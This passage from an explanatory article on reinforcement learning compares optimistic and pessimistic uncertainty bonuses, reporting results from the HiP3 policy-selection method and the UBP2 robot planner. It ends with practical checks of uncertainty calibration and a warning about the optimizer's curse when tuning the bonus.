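| Hopper, random | 45.7 | 100.6 | 74.2 | 31.6 |
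| Hopper, replay | 78.6 | 102.2 | 86.5 | 37.7 |
| Average | 57.2 | 86.2 | 68.2 | 33.8 |

In all four cases, the pessimist did better on the original task and the optimist did better on the changed task. One of those differences is only 1.5 points, and no error bars are given. Oddly, the optimist scored higher on the changed task than on the original in three of the four cases, although the changes were supposed to make the task harder.

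"Optimistic" here again means maximising predicted reward without a bonus, so the experiment compares an η near zero with a negative η. The uncertainty measure is the largest spread that any model in an ensemble predicts. This spread can reflect noise in the environment as well as a lack of data.

These agents could learn from 100,000 further steps in a simulator, where a fall does no lasting damage. A robot that had to perform the changed task without further learning would still have reason to plan for the worst, so the result is compatible with the case for worst-case planning when deployment differs from training.

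Since designers may not know which kind of task is coming, the researchers' method, HiP3, postpones the choice:

1. Offline, it builds a pool of 100 policies with different balances between predicted reward and uncertainty.
2. It tries each policy once on the new task and keeps the best five.
3. At every step, a bandit method called LinUCB picks one of the five. It predicts each policy's immediate reward from the current state and adds a bonus for uncertainty.
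4. The agent acts with the chosen policy and fine-tunes only that one.

An optimistic rule chooses among policies with different degrees of pessimism. Across 12 logs, HiP3 averaged 88.6 on the same tasks and 77.3 on the changed ones. The strongest competitor in the main comparison, a method that learns from scratch, averaged 71.9 and 59.4.

The 100,000-step budget doesn't include the trials in step 2, which can take up to 50,000 steps. When the researchers ranked the policies from the log instead, the average on four changed tasks fell only from 82.1 to 78.4, so the extra steps don't explain most of the advantage.

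Switching to fine-tuning also lowered performance at first. Half of the 24 runs examined needed 12,000 steps or more to recover, and all had recovered by 38,000 steps. The paper suggests keeping the offline policy as a fallback during this period.

### When reversing the bonus fails

One simple way to combine optimism during learning with pessimism during deployment is to turn the bonus into a penalty when learning ends. Nabail and colleagues tried this with UBP2, the robot planner that explores by adding a bonus for uncertainty. Their normal evaluation uses no bonus. In an extra test on four tasks, they multiplied the bonus by −1, so the planner avoided uncertain plans. The table gives success rates in percent.

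| Task | No bonus or penalty | Penalty for uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee button | 86.2 | 51.0 |
| Faucet open | 89.5 | 85.9 |
| Sweep into | 36.4 | 6.4 |
| Drawer open | 77.7 | 30.8 |

Success fell sharply on three of the four tasks. With the penalty, the standard errors were 20 points or more on every task except "Sweep into", so the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain.

Nabail and colleagues speculate that their uncertainty estimate is useful for finding new things to learn but is not a reliable sign of danger. That is plausible for robots that handle objects. A robot's motion is probably hardest to predict when it touches something, and it has to touch things to press a button or open a drawer, so penalising uncertainty could discourage it from doing its task.

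Other explanations remain possible. The test used only one penalty size, equal to the bonus tuned for exploration, and a smaller penalty might have done less harm. The normal evaluation also relies on the learned policy, while the reversed test puts the penalty into the planner, so the sign may not be the only difference.

The experiment is compatible with the case for pessimism with fixed data, because UBP2 had sought out uncertain plans throughout training and had probably already corrected many of its worst overestimates. After such training, dropping the bonus may be enough, without adding a penalty.

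### Checking the attitude before relying on it

A designer can test an uncertainty estimate before using it. If a model gives 95% intervals for 200 outcomes held out of training, about 190 should fall inside. If only 150 do, the intervals are too narrow. Some of the test cases should come from situations absent from the training data, because a model can be well calibrated near its data and badly wrong elsewhere. Nabail and colleagues acknowledge that neural ensembles may not be as well calibrated as the statistical models in their proofs.

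Even a calibrated uncertainty estimate may not justify a penalty. To check, the designer can sort trial runs by uncertainty and compare predicted returns with actual returns. If the most uncertain runs return much less than predicted, a penalty corrects a real error. If they return about what the model predicted, a penalty only steers the agent away from options it had valued correctly.

The designer also needs to reconsider the sign of η when the phase changes, such as when the label budget runs out or fine-tuning starts. Where mistakes have serious consequences, the designer can relax a penalty gradually.

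Finally, the designer can vary η and see how much the results change. The values should include zero as well as positive and negative numbers, because comparing only one bonus with one penalty would miss the possibility that no adjustment works best. If performance is similar over a wide range, the exact value matters little. If a small change in η reverses the agent's choice, the data are not enough to tell which choice is better, and collecting more may help more than further tuning.

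These tests need many runs, and picking the best setting brings back the optimizer's curse. If a designer tries 20 equally good values of η, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest score will be about 9 points too high on average. The designer therefore needs fresh runs to measure how well the chosen setting performs.
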